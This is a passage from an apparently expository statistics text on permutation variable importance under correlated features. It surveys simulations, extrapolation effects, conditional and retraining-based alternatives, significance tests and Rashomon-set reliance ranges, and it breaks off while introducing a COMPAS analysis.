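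The overestimate was largest when trees had few candidate features at each split, because a correlated feature could then be chosen near the top of a tree when competing features weren't among the candidates. The paper therefore recommends trying several values of this setting. It also recommends growing enough trees that a new random seed doesn't systematically change the scores.

### The same design with and without a real effect

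Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, reran the design with 500 datasets of 2,000 rows, partly to settle a disagreement. Nicodemus and Malley had reported in 2009 that forests favour uncorrelated features, whereas Strobl, a co-author of the new study, had found the reverse. The answer depends on which splits one counts. Correlated features dominated the first splits, but over all splits the forests used the uncorrelated features $x_5$ and $x_6$ slightly more often, because correlated features compete for places in the same tree.

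The permutation scores reflected how often a feature was used in the first splits more than how often it was used overall, and the correlated features often scored higher than the others. The scores lay between the coefficients from regressing on each feature alone and those from regressing on all twelve together. For $x_4$, the regression on that feature alone gives a coefficient of 10.8, while the full regression correctly gives zero. With eight candidate features per split instead of three, the scores moved closer to the true coefficients.

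The team then set every coefficient to zero and kept the correlations. The correlated features scored only about 0.014 higher than the others in a standard forest, and the gap was even smaller in the conditional inference forests that Strobl had used, which choose splits by significance tests. Nicodemus and colleagues call the inflation negligible and the score unbiased when no feature has an effect. That is slightly generous, since 0.014 is roughly 3% of the variance of the outcome, which here is pure noise. Still, the result shows that correlation alone hardly makes useless features look important, and that at least one feature in a correlated group must have a real effect for the others to gain much importance from it.

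Dividing the score by its standard error made it more misleading. When no feature had an effect, the divided scores of the correlated features were clearly inflated. When features did have effects, the divided score ranked $x_5$ and $x_6$ highest instead, because the forests had used them more often, which made their standard errors smaller. An analyst could reverse the order of $x_1$ and $x_5$ by changing a software option.

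Nicodemus and colleagues argue that the gain for correlated features can be useful. In genetic association studies, researchers look for places in the genome that affect a disease, and markers that lie close together are usually correlated. If a causal variant raises its neighbors' scores, the whole region is easier to find. For small studies that aim to separate influential features from those merely correlated with them, they recommend a conditional score. Their argument seems a fair defense of using the permutation score to find regions, but it depends on correlation reflecting physical closeness, and it gives no reason to trust the order of markers within a region.

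### Ten features with known coefficients

In the twelve-feature design, it's hard to tell how much of the problem comes from the score and how much from the forest. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, the retitled version of Hooker and Mentch's 2019 paper, separate the two by applying the same score to three kinds of model. Their formula is

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon .$$

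Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. All the features are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which the authors link through a Gaussian copula, making them correlated without changing the distribution of either. They generated 2,000 rows, then trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression. They shuffled each feature's values across the training rows, and for forests they also calculated the out-of-bag score. They recorded only the rank of each feature, so that differences of scale would not affect the comparison, and averaged the ranks over repeated runs (50 according to the text, 10 according to a figure caption).

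With no correlation, permutation importance ranked the features in order of their coefficients for all three models, with $x_1$ to $x_5$ tied. With a correlation of 0.9, the order stayed the same for the linear regression. For the forests and neural networks, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rose above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one.

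The forests' ranking looks worse if importance is judged by removal instead of by the order of the coefficients. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that, for the true formula, the conditional score of $x_1$ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises to 0.9, while the ordinary score stays at 0.167. Under the definitions used here, the correlated pair should therefore either tie with $x_3$ or rank below it.

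More data reduced the error in the rankings but did not always remove it. The authors lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, below those of $x_3$ to $x_5$, and tested between 100 and 5,000 rows at seven levels of correlation. In small samples, any correlation made the pair look more important than $x_3$ to $x_5$, especially with the out-of-bag score. In larger samples, the error disappeared for weak correlations. For strong ones it shrank, but the pair's average rank, counting up from the least important feature, never fell below 5. The paper's text gives 5 as the correct value, while a caption gives 4. The caption must be right, because three features now have a coefficient of 0.8 and share places 3 to 5, which average 4. Strongly correlated features therefore still ranked too high with 5,000 rows.

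Other groups have confirmed the result for forests. In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann generated 1,000 rows with four equally important features, two of them correlated. Once the correlation exceeded 0.5, the correlated pair took the top two places in the forests' rankings in nearly every run. Overfitting to the shuffled rows can't explain this, because those rows were held out from training. A support vector machine, another flexible kind of model, showed the same effect more weakly. A linear model ranked the four features more or less at random, which is correct because they were equally important.

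The finding is less certain for neural networks. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test and again saw the pair's scores rise in forests, but in their neural networks the scores stayed close to those for independent features. A likely reason is that their networks had almost recovered the linear formula behind the data, and so behaved like a linear model. The networks' mean squared error on new rows was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, compared with 0.12 for the forests.

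### How models predict where there are no data

Hooker and colleagues blame extrapolation, and demonstrate it with a simulation in which only $x_1$ affects the outcome, $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$. A second feature, $x_2$, has no effect on the outcome but has a copula correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. They trained random forests on 200 rows and repeated the simulation 100 times.

On a plot of $x_1$ against $x_2$, the training rows lie in a band along the diagonal. Shuffling $x_2$ scatters the points over the whole square, including the two empty corners where one feature is high and the other low. In the original data, fewer than one row in a thousand has $x_1$ and $x_2$ more than 0.5 apart, so a table of 200 rows will usually contain none. After a shuffle, about one row in four has values that far apart.

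A tree also makes predictions for these points, because its groups are rectangles that together cover the whole square. Each prediction is an average over the training rows in a group, so a rectangle that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some data. From the corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, it can extend up to rows where both features are high, or sideways to rows where both are low. The outcomes in those two places are very different, and the feature the tree happened to split on determines which ones it uses.

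If both features in a row are 0.9, the true average outcome is 0.9, and it stays 0.9 when the shuffle changes $x_2$ to 0.1. A tree with a single split on $x_1$ at 0.5 predicts about 0.75 before and after the shuffle. A tree with a single split on $x_2$ at 0.5 predicts about 0.72 before the shuffle, because rows with high $x_2$ mostly have high $x_1$. After the shuffle, the row falls on the low side of that split, and the tree predicts about 0.28. The prediction of a forest with equal numbers of both trees therefore drops from 0.73 to 0.52, which increases the error and gives $x_2$ a positive score.

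Real trees make many more splits, but these can't correct the mistake, because a group of rows with $x_2$ near 0.1 contains hardly any with $x_1$ near 0.9. If the features were independent, there would be enough such rows for the tree to learn that $x_2$ doesn't matter. In the experiment, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$ within the band where there were data, as they should, but outside it they depended on both features.

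This explains why a useless feature appears important, but not why the scores of both $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise in the ten-feature test, where both have equal, real effects. Hooker and colleagues add that correlation strengthens the pair's joint signal, so trees split on one or the other more often. The arithmetic supports this, since a regression on $x_1$ alone would give it a coefficient of about 1.9, which includes most of the effect of $x_2$. That is more than the 1.5 of $x_{10}$, the strongest feature in the formula. The preference that Strobl and colleagues found in early splits thus determines which features the trees use, and extrapolation raises the error when those features are shuffled.

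Neural networks fail in another way. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 of them on data from the same one-feature formula and found that the networks' predictions differed more the farther the inputs were from the training rows. They suspect a cause similar to the wild swings of a high-degree polynomial beyond the range of its data. Squared error penalizes swings in either direction, so they raise the score even if the average prediction over many networks is about right. A single network's score can therefore be badly off in a way that a second training run would not reproduce. Training several networks and comparing their scores should reveal some of this variation, but it wouldn't help with forests, which tend to make the same errors every time.

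A linear regression also extrapolates, continuing its straight lines into the empty corners, but the true formula in these tests is linear, so the lines give the right values there. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* supports this explanation with simulated and real examples. When the fitted model extrapolated reliably, the permutation score ranked the features much as a method that avoids extrapolation did, but the alternative method came closer to the truth when the model extrapolated poorly.

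### A test for extrapolation

An analyst with a forest trained on real data can check how far shuffling moves rows from the training data. Foote and Krizanc (2025) offer a significance test for this, called *TRIP* (Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation). For any row, they calculate the average distance to the training rows that fall in the same leaf of each tree. These distances grow if shuffling a feature moves rows into regions with no training data.

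Some distance is normal even for an independent feature, so the test needs a baseline. Before training, the analyst adds a column of random numbers between 0 and 1, which is independent of everything else. For each row, the test compares the distance after shuffling the real feature with the distance after shuffling the random one. To see whether the average difference could be due to chance, it repeatedly swaps the two distances in randomly chosen rows and recalculates the average. A low p-value means shuffling the real feature causes more extrapolation than shuffling a feature known to be independent.

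In a simulation with eight features, two of them correlated, the p-values for the correlated pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the medians for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. A table of correlations would not have shown this dependence, because their correlation is zero even though either one almost determines the other. Weaker dependence gave less clear results. In a group of three features with correlations of 0.25, the middle half of the p-values ran from about 0.3 to 0.7. Foote and Krizanc leave the interpretation of such values to the analyst and warn against relying on the usual threshold of 0.05.

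The evidence that the test detects distorted scores is weaker than that for detecting extrapolation. Foote and Krizanc use the conditional score as the true importance and treat any large excess of the ordinary score as inflation caused by extrapolation. But the two scores differ even for the true formula, which extrapolates without error. At a correlation of 0.75, with variances and coefficients of 1, the ordinary score is 2 and the conditional score is 0.875. Part of the gap they observed therefore comes from the scores' different definitions. A low p-value is better read as a sign that the score depends on predictions the data can't support than as proof that the score is too high.

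The test works only for models made of trees, and it becomes unreliable when there are many features, because distances between rows then become too similar to compare. With 50 to 150 rows, the p-values of dependent features rose steadily as the number of features grew from 10 to 250, and changing the distance formula didn't solve the problem. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the features into a few components. They reduced 630 genes from a prostate cancer study to seven components, and the test picked out the three whose ordinary and conditional scores differed most. However, the scores then apply to combinations of genes, so they don't show how important any single gene is.

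### From simulated to real data

The simulations show that the error exists and how it arises, but not how large it is in practice. Hooker and colleagues kept the noise small to make the effect easier to see. All the main designs use linear formulas, which suit linear regression but are awkward for trees, which can only approximate a slope with steps. The ranking of the three kinds of model might therefore differ on other data.

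Borgonovo and colleagues trained three models on the well-known Boston housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 features. The most accurate was a linear regression that included interactions between pairs of features. Shuffling one of its features, a measure of residential zoning, raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of house prices in the data is only 84. When they instead drew new values that fit the rest of the row, the error rose by only 0.72. The random forest's scores were much less affected. A forest averages outcomes from the training data, so its predictions can't fall outside their range, whereas a product of two features can become very large when the combination is unrealistic. So the advice to trust the scores of linear models and distrust those of forests holds for the simulated formulas, but not in general.

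Real features can also depend on one another more strictly than simulated ones do. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes an example from telescopes that record flashes of light in the atmosphere. The density of each image is calculated from its size, width and length, so shuffling any one of the four alone produces internally inconsistent records. The paper describes the effect on the scores as "non-negligible".

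Without a known formula, a disagreement between two scores is hard to interpret. When Hooker and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high if they only shuffled it and low if they also retrained the forest. The disagreement could come from extrapolation, or the original forest could have relied on temperature even though a retrained one could do without it. Strobl and colleagues had a similar case when studying which short protein fragments bind to a target. Polarity at the third position rose from 11th place among 104 features to 7th under their conditional score, and they concluded that it really was more important than two features that had ranked above it. Their simulations make this plausible, but only further experiments on the fragments could confirm it.

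## Alternatives that respect correlation, and how they fare

The second scores in the protein and bicycle examples avoid unrealistic rows in different ways. For the protein fragments, Strobl and her co-authors kept the forest fixed and shuffled each feature only among similar rows. For the bicycle rentals, Hooker and his co-authors shuffled a column and then trained a new forest on the altered table. Most alternatives to ordinary shuffling follow one of these two approaches. Both take more work, because the first requires some model of how the features depend on one another and the second requires more training.

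### Replacement values that fit the row

Conditional permutation importance differs from the ordinary score only in how the analyst chooses the new values. Ideally, a feature's new value comes from a row that matches the current row on every other feature. Real datasets rarely contain such rows, so every practical method is an approximation.

Strobl and colleagues use bins, which they take from the forest's own trees. For each tree, the procedure is:

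1. Measure the tree's accuracy on its out-of-bag rows.
2. Choose the features to condition on, for example those with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the feature of interest, and collect every cutpoint at which the tree splits on them.
3. Extend each cutpoint across the whole feature space, so that together they form a grid.
4. Shuffle the feature of interest only among rows in the same cell of the grid, and measure how far accuracy falls.

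The score is the average fall over all trees. It needs no new training, but it depends on the width of the bins. In the earlier example of $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$ with a correlation of 0.9, the ordinary score of $x_1$ is 2 and the exact conditional score is 0.38. Shuffling $x_1$ separately within the upper and lower halves of $x_2$ gives 0.97, and four equal bins give 0.61. Narrower bins would come closer to 0.38, but each cell must contain enough rows to shuffle. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* points out that conditioning on many features forces the bins to be wide, so the model may still have to extrapolate substantially.

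In the twelve-feature simulation, binning brought the score of $x_1$ almost level with that of its independent counterpart $x_5$. The scores of $x_3$ and $x_4$ fell but were still too high. Strobl and her co-authors count the near-tie as a success because the two coefficients are equal in size. But with the true formula as the model and exact conditional draws, $x_1$ would score only 6.6, against 50 for $x_5$. The binned score falls between the ordinary and the conditional score, so its agreement with the coefficients is partly luck.

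Residual shuffling replaces the bins with a second model, which predicts the feature from the other features. The analyst subtracts these predictions from the real values, shuffles the differences (the residuals) across rows and adds them back to the predictions. In the two-feature example, a row with $x_2 = 2$ has a predicted $x_1$ of 1.8, and after the shuffle its new $x_1$ will usually lie between 0.9 and 2.7. Ordinary shuffling would make it negative half the time. The method requires one extra model per feature.

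The method can still produce impossible values, because a residual from one row may be too large for another. Borgonovo and colleagues show that when two features range from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.95, some of the new points fall outside that range. Their remedy is to use the ranks of each column's values to convert it to a normal distribution, shuffle the residuals on that scale, and convert back. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the features' dependence fits a Gaussian copula, meaning the converted columns are jointly normal.

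Knockoffs are synthetic copies of all the features, made without using the outcome. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of originals and knockoffs unchanged. This condition is stricter than the one for conditional draws because knockoffs were originally designed to select features while limiting false discoveries. An analyst can also replace one column with its knockoff and measure the rise in error, as with any other conditional draw.

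The R package by Burk and colleagues offers several ways to draw the new values. One method assumes that all features are jointly normal, which is fast but works only for continuous features. Tree-based methods can also handle categories, and the most flexible of them, adversarial random forests, takes more computation. An analyst can also condition on only some of the other features. Conditioning on none gives the ordinary permutation score.

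### Retraining without the feature

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) directly measures how well an algorithm performs without a feature. The analyst trains a model on all the features, deletes one column, retrains with the same algorithm and compares the two models' errors on the same held-out rows. Neither model has to make predictions for unrealistic rows. Each feature requires an extra round of training. If the algorithm has random elements, Burk et al. recommend repeating the refits to get a stable score.

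LOCO describes the learning algorithm rather than a model already in use. A hospital's current model may depend heavily on blood pressure even though a retrained one could manage without it. If the blood pressure readings became unreliable, the current model could lose much of its accuracy even though blood pressure had a low LOCO score.

Permute-and-relearn shuffles a column before retraining instead of deleting it. The new model should learn to ignore the shuffled column, and because both models have the same number of columns, Hooker and Mentch consider the comparison statistically fairer than with deletion. In *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that deleting one column or shuffling it before retraining gave nearly the same accuracy on several public datasets. When they shuffled three or more columns of one dataset, accuracy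 fell noticeably further than with deletion because, they explain, the forest more often had only noise to choose from at a split.

Tabular foundation models could greatly reduce the computation needed for retraining. A developer trains such a network once, on a large collection of tables, and it then takes a new training table as input and makes predictions without further fitting. Testing the model without a column therefore requires only another round of prediction. A full ranking still takes one round per feature, and each round must process the whole training table.

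### The Sobol-MDA

For random forests, Bénard and colleagues devised a way to estimate the loss from removing a feature without growing a new forest. Their Sobol-MDA works as follows:

1. Send the training rows and the out-of-bag rows down each tree. Wherever the tree splits on the feature of interest, send the row down both branches, so that it can end in several leaves.
2. For each out-of-bag row, find the training rows that reach all the same leaves, and use their average outcome as the tree's new prediction.
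3. Average these predictions over the trees, compute the squared error, subtract the original forest's out-of-bag error and divide by the variance of the outcome.

The second step is essential. A well-known algorithm for computing SHAP values in trees also sends rows down both branches, but it keeps the old leaf averages and combines them with weights that are correct only for independent features. In the two-product example, that shortcut gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 0.22 and 0.23, wrongly ranking them above $x_4$ and $x_5$, which scored 0.13. The Sobol-MDA gave 0.05 and 0.08, close to the true total Sobol indices of 0.07 and 0.10.

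The Sobol-MDA's computing time doesn't depend on the number of features, while retraining time grows with the square of that number. Bénard and his co-authors prove that the score converges to the total Sobol index, but only under strict conditions. The number of leaves in each tree must grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of rows, so the trees must be far smaller than the trees in a typical forest.

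A harder test used 1,000 simulated rows with 200 features in five groups of 40. Features in the same group had a correlation of 0.8, and only one feature per group affected the outcome. The Sobol-MDA ranked the five relevant features as the top five with probability 0.90. The Ishwaran-Kogalur version of ordinary shuffling did so with probability 0.33, and the Breiman-Cutler version never did. Ordinary shuffling should in theory have succeeded, because the formula for the outcome is additive and the five relevant features are independent of each other, but irrelevant features from the strongest feature's group ranked above weaker relevant ones.

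A retraining method also never found all five, even though it estimates the right quantity, as the Sobol-MDA does. It splits the data several times, which adds noise, and some useless features scored about 0.03 when the strongest feature scored only 0.042.

### Why near-duplicates can both score near zero

The conditional and retraining-based scores of an ideal prediction rule agree up to a factor of two, and Hooker and Mentch prove the same for fitted linear models. Let $\beta_j$ be the least-squares coefficient of feature *j*, and let $\delta_j$ be the part of the feature that a linear regression on the others can't predict. If the analyst deletes the feature and refits, the other features take over everything except that part, so the mean squared error rises by

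$$\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta_j).$$

Conditional shuffling raises the error by twice as much as deleting the feature and retraining. The printed theorem also gives a factor of two for permute-and-relearn. That looks like a mistake, since least squares gives a shuffled column a coefficient close to zero, which has the same effect as deleting it. The constant doesn't change the feature ranking in either case.

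All these scores shrink as a feature becomes easier to predict from the others. The table shows the scores for $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$ when both features have variance 1.

| Score | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, ordinary shuffling | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_1$, conditional shuffling | 2 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| $x_1$, LOCO or permute-and-relearn | 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
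| Both features, shuffled together | 4 | 7.6 | 7.96 |
| Both features, deleted before retraining | 2 | 3.8 | 3.98 |

When the two features have a correlation of 0.99, each looks dispensable, even though the outcome depends only on them and noise. An analyst who deleted both because of their low scores would lose all the model's predictive power.

In the ten-feature simulation, the conditional target for each feature in the correlated pair falls to 0.033. Both therefore rank below $x_7$, which has a target of 0.044 although its coefficient is half as large as theirs. When Borgonovo and his co-authors estimated the conditional scores with their residual method, the scores for linear models and neural networks came close to the targets, while those for forests varied more. Hooker and Mentch found that conditional draws, deletion and permute-and-relearn gave the same feature ranking for all three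 kinds of model, apart from random variation.

Hooker and Mentch note that in a linear model an analyst could undo the shrinkage by dividing each score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. For near-duplicates, this divides one tiny estimate by another, so the result is likely to be unstable. For other models, they consider it most reliable to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and retrain.

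Shuffling correlated columns as a group in the fixed model takes less computation, no more than shuffling a single column. The analyst applies the same shuffle to every column in the group, so that values from one row stay together, and measures the rise in error. In the flats example, shuffling rooms and floor area together gives an average importance of 4.0 whether the formula uses rooms or area, whereas the conditional score is zero for both columns under either formula. But a group score doesn't show which column in the group matters, and it depends on how the analyst chooses the groups. If a column in the group is also correlated with one outside it, the shuffle still creates unrealistic rows.

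Zhou and colleagues score a feature by deleting all the features correlated with it, then comparing a forest trained with that feature to one trained without it. The score shows what the feature can contribute when its substitutes are absent, so near-duplicates both score high. In a dataset of wheat kernels, compactness is an exact function of area and perimeter, and its ordinary permutation score was near zero. The new method raised that score slightly and the scores of area and perimeter substantially. It also greatly raised the score for the length of the kernel's groove. A second version of the method, which sorts the features into separate clusters, left the groove's score unchanged because the clustering had separated it from area and perimeter.

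### House prices, bicycles and donor kidneys

The real datasets below have no known correct feature ranking, so they can show how much the scores disagree but not which score is right.

The methods disagree most on the linear regression for the Boston housing data. Ordinary shuffling ranked residential zoning (ZN) first, ahead of property tax, access to highways and crime. Residual shuffling on the bell-curve scale cut the zoning score from about 220 to 0.72 and the crime score from about 95 to 0.65, leaving tax and highway access as the most important features. Knockoffs lowered the zoning score only to 54. Both methods are supposed to draw from the same conditional distribution, so at least one of them probably failed to reproduce it.

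The choice of score mattered less for the other two models. In the neural network, highway access and tax were the top two features under every score, although ordinary shuffling scored highway access about four times as high as residual shuffling did. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the effect of extrapolation on this network as low, which is fair for the ranking but not for the size of the scores. The random forest's scores changed little.

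SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among the features, had the same problem in the linear regression. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, SHAP assigned 448 to property tax. The calculation had run the model on unrealistic combinations of features, for which the model predicted prices as low as −1,000.

In the bicycle data, most of the 14 features had similar ranks under out-of-bag shuffling and permute-and-relearn. The clearest exception was temperature, which ranked high only without retraining. Hooker and Mentch warn that someone screening features by the out-of-bag score might keep temperature and discard the year, which could harm later analysis. Temperature's rank probably differs because the public dataset also records the "feels-like" temperature, a close substitute that a retrained forest can use.

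Wies, Miltenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, trained a random forest on about 60,000 American kidney transplants to predict how long patients lived without losing the new kidney. An index of donor-organ quality had the second-highest permutation importance of 29 features, at 0.0087. But American allocation rules direct better organs to patients with a better prognosis, so some of that importance might reflect the patients' own health instead.

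To find out, they trained another forest to predict organ quality from the other 28 features, replaced the quality index with the residuals and retrained the survival forest. Organ quality became substantially less important but still ranked second. The scores of the patients' age, diabetes and overall prognosis rose, which suggests that the original forest had been using organ quality as a proxy for them. The result depends on the model used to compute the residuals. If that model overfits, the residuals are too small and organ quality looks less important than it is. If it is too simple, some of the shared information remains in the residuals.

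### Is unrestricted shuffling wrong?

Critics argue that the ordinary score measures something few people want to know. Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, give the example of hospitals that assess the health of unborn babies. Hospitals with high standards have both well-trained staff and clean floors, so clean floors are correlated with correct diagnoses even though they contribute nothing to them. A forest may give clean floors a high permutation score, while a conditional score would compare only hospitals with similarly trained staff. Boulesteix and her colleagues, including Strobl, still call the ordinary score's behavior "not outright wrong", because there are several legitimate concepts of importance.

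Conditioning can also give a low score to a feature that affects the outcome. In the same example, a hospital's general standards affect diagnosis through staff training. When the data include training, the standards add little information and get a low conditional score, even though raising them would improve diagnosis. Neither score is enough to establish what causes what.

The main defense of ordinary shuffling is that it describes the model as it stands. If a sensor fails and starts sending values unrelated to the rest of the row, the model will receive the same kind of unrealistic rows that shuffling creates, and someone planning for that failure needs to know the resulting errors. This defense doesn't help a scientist who wants to learn about the outcome, because the model's behavior on impossible rows is not evidence about the world.

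A second defense concerns features that share information. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* considers a linear model with two correlated features and a third, independent one. Suppose that all three have a variance of 1, the first two have coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and the third has a coefficient of 0.2. Removing either of the first two increases the loss by 0.02, while removing the third increases it by 0.04. The third feature therefore ranks first, although a unit change in it moves the prediction only a fifth as much as a unit change in either of the others. According to the paper, the correlation also may not last, and if someone later controls the first two features separately, their full coefficients will matter.

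This argument supports giving correlated features full credit, but not unrestricted shuffling, which the same paper rejects because of extrapolation. The paper's own method divides a feature's range into narrow intervals and measures how the prediction changes when a row's value moves from one end of its interval to the other. It then adds up these changes along paths through the data and uses the variance of the resulting curves as the score. The model never predicts far from real rows. In an additive model, the score is the variance of the feature's own contribution, which is half the ordinary permutation score.

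Borgonovo and his co-authors tested two simpler scores of this kind on the ten-feature simulation. One ranked the correlated pair level with $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, in line with their coefficients, but the other gave values and ranks far from the conditional target. So the choice of formula matters even when the model stays close to the data. These methods also can't repair a badly trained model. When two features are nearly identical, the data contain little information about how to divide the effect between them, and the score reproduces whatever division came out of training.

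The case against unrestricted shuffling therefore seems strong for scientific questions, but that doesn't mean the conditional score should replace it everywhere. A conditional score can show whether a feature is redundant given the rest. A score that evaluates the model near the observed data, without discounting information the feature shares with others, is better for judging the size of a feature's effect.

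### Significance tests and their limits

A small positive score may be due to chance, but a t-test on the rise in error across rows is not a valid way to check this for either LOCO or conditional scores. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, explain that a well-trained model hardly uses a useless feature, so the differences in error shrink toward zero in every row. The variance of these differences vanishes along with their average, so the bell-curve approximation behind the t-test fails.

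Statisticians have proposed several repairs. One computes the two errors for LOCO on separate data, which restores the variance but makes real effects harder to detect. Another artificially increases the variance, which makes the test very conservative. A third uses the Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks instead of averages but needs rows the model wasn't trained on. In simulations with 300 rows and 50 features, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that tests of this kind generally missed too many real effects, and that LOCO with separate data also failed to keep false positives at the intended rate.

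Conditional scores have a useful property called double robustness. The score of a useless feature can be wrong because the model gives the feature some weight or because the method draws unsuitable replacement values. Reyero Lobo and his co-authors prove that, for smooth models, the error from imperfect draws is proportional to the product of these two faults. If both shrink to about a tenth of their size, the error shrinks to about a hundredth, so either a good model or good draws can keep it small. The guarantee covers only useless features, so it doesn't show that the scores of useful ones are accurate.

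Knockoffs instead guarantee a limit on the expected share of useless features among those selected. Each feature gets a score for how much more useful it is than its knockoff copy. A useless feature is equally likely to score above or below zero, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many large positive ones are due to chance. If 20 features score above a threshold and one scores at least as far below zero, the estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + 1)/20, or 10%. But replacing one column at a time with its copy in a fixed model and comparing errors breaks the symmetry this calculation requires. Valid knockoffs are also hard to construct for real data.

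The semi-knockoff test avoids both problems by creating two replacement values for each row. One comes from a model that predicts the feature from the other features, and the other from a model that also uses the outcome. Both add a shuffled residual to the prediction, as in residual shuffling. If the feature is useless, the outcome doesn't help to predict it, so both replacements should lead to equally large errors. If it is useful, the second replacement should be closer to the real value and cause a smaller error. A Wilcoxon test then compares the errors, and the method needs no separate test data.

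In the simulations, this test detected more real effects than tests that split the data, especially in small samples. Its p-values are exactly valid when the two prediction models for the feature are known. When the analyst must estimate them, the proof shows only that the two sets of errors become similar as the data grow, and the argument for the test's validity relies partly on a conjecture.

Other tests address different questions. Wies and colleagues repeatedly drew 63.2% of the transplant records, recomputed the residuals and retrained the forest. They found strong evidence that part of organ quality's importance came from the other features and that the remainder was above zero (p < 0.001 for each). Burk and colleagues offer a corrected t-test that compares errors across repeated train-test splits, so it tests how much the learning algorithm relies on a feature. Other researchers have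 evaluated this test for ordinary permutation importance, but nobody has specifically examined how well it works for LOCO. Testing many features also requires a correction for the number of tests, because at the usual 5% level about five of every hundred useless features would appear significant by chance.

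## Comparisons of equally accurate models

A significance test can show whether a score is larger than chance would produce, but the score still describes one model or one learning algorithm. When features overlap, another model may predict equally well while relying on different features. This happened with the two rent formulas for the flats because rooms and floor area carried exactly the same information, but near-duplicate features cause almost the same problem.

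### Two models with the same error

In the earlier formula, $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$, the features have a correlation of 0.99, and the features and the noise each have variance 1. One analyst's model predicts $2x_1$ and another's predicts $2x_2$. Both have a mean squared error of 1.02, compared with 1 for the true formula. In a test set of 200 rows, that difference of 0.02 is about as large as its standard error, so the data would often fail to show that the true formula is better.

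Shuffling $x_1$ leaves the error of the second analyst's model at 1.02. It raises the error of the first analyst's model to 8.98, because that model's predictions (variance 4) are now unrelated to the outcome (variance 4.98). The first analyst would report that $x_1$ is essential and the second that it is useless, and each would be right about their own model.

### The range of importance among good models

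Fisher and colleagues propose looking at every good model instead of choosing one. They measure each model *f* by its model reliance, the error ratio introduced earlier:

$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)} .$$

To estimate the error after scrambling, they combine each row with the feature's value from every other row, which avoids the randomness of shuffling. For rooms in the flats example, this gives an error of 5.3, compared with an average of 4.5 over all shuffles, because a shuffle sometimes puts a flat's own value back. Dividing 5.3 by the error before scrambling, 0.5, gives the model's reliance on rooms, 10.6. In the near-duplicate example, reliance on $x_1$ is 8.8 for the first analyst's model and 1 for the second's.

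The analyst then chooses a class of models, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a margin $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose error is within the margin of the reference model's:

$$e_{\text{orig}}(f) - e_{\text{orig}}(f_{\text{ref}}) \le \epsilon .$$

The set of models in a class that are about as accurate as the best one is called the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature in this set. If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class depends on it. A wide range means that some good models rely on the feature much more than others do.

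To see how correlation and the margin affect the range, suppose the class contains every model of the form $(1+w)x_1 + (1-w)x_2$. The first analyst's model has $w = 1$, the second's has $w = -1$, and the true formula, which serves as the reference, has $w = 0$. If the correlation is *c*, a model's error is $1 + 2(1-c)w^2$, and shuffling $x_1$ adds $2(1+w)(1+cw)$ to it. The table shows the resulting ranges.

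| Margin | Reliance on $x_1$, correlation 0 | Reliance on $x_1$, correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.89 to 3.09 | 1.50 to 5.46 |
| 0.02 | 2.76 to 3.16 | 1.00 to 8.80 |
| 0.05 | 2.60 to 3.21 | 1.00 to 13.61 |

When the features are independent, all the good models give them roughly the same importance. With near-duplicates, allowing 2% more error admits both models in which $x_1$ is useless and models in which it is by far the most important feature. A single model's score would not show this range.

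Finding the ends of the range requires searching the whole set of models. Fisher and colleagues do this efficiently for linear models and for kernel regression, which predicts from a row's similarity to known rows. They leave neural networks as an open problem.

### Race, sex and the COMPAS score

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, so outsiders can't shuffle its inputs. Fisher and colleagues instead trained models to predict COMPAS scores and asked how much any accurate model could rely on race and sex.

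They used public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, all recorded as African-American or Caucasian. The outcome was the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the person reoffended. They used 500 defendants to set up a class of kernel regressions and a reference model, and the other 2,873 to measure reliance. The margin was 10% of the cross-validated error, which was calculated from the 500 alone and estimates error on new cases. They scrambled race and sex together as one group, and age, number of prior offenses and whether the current charge was a felony as another.

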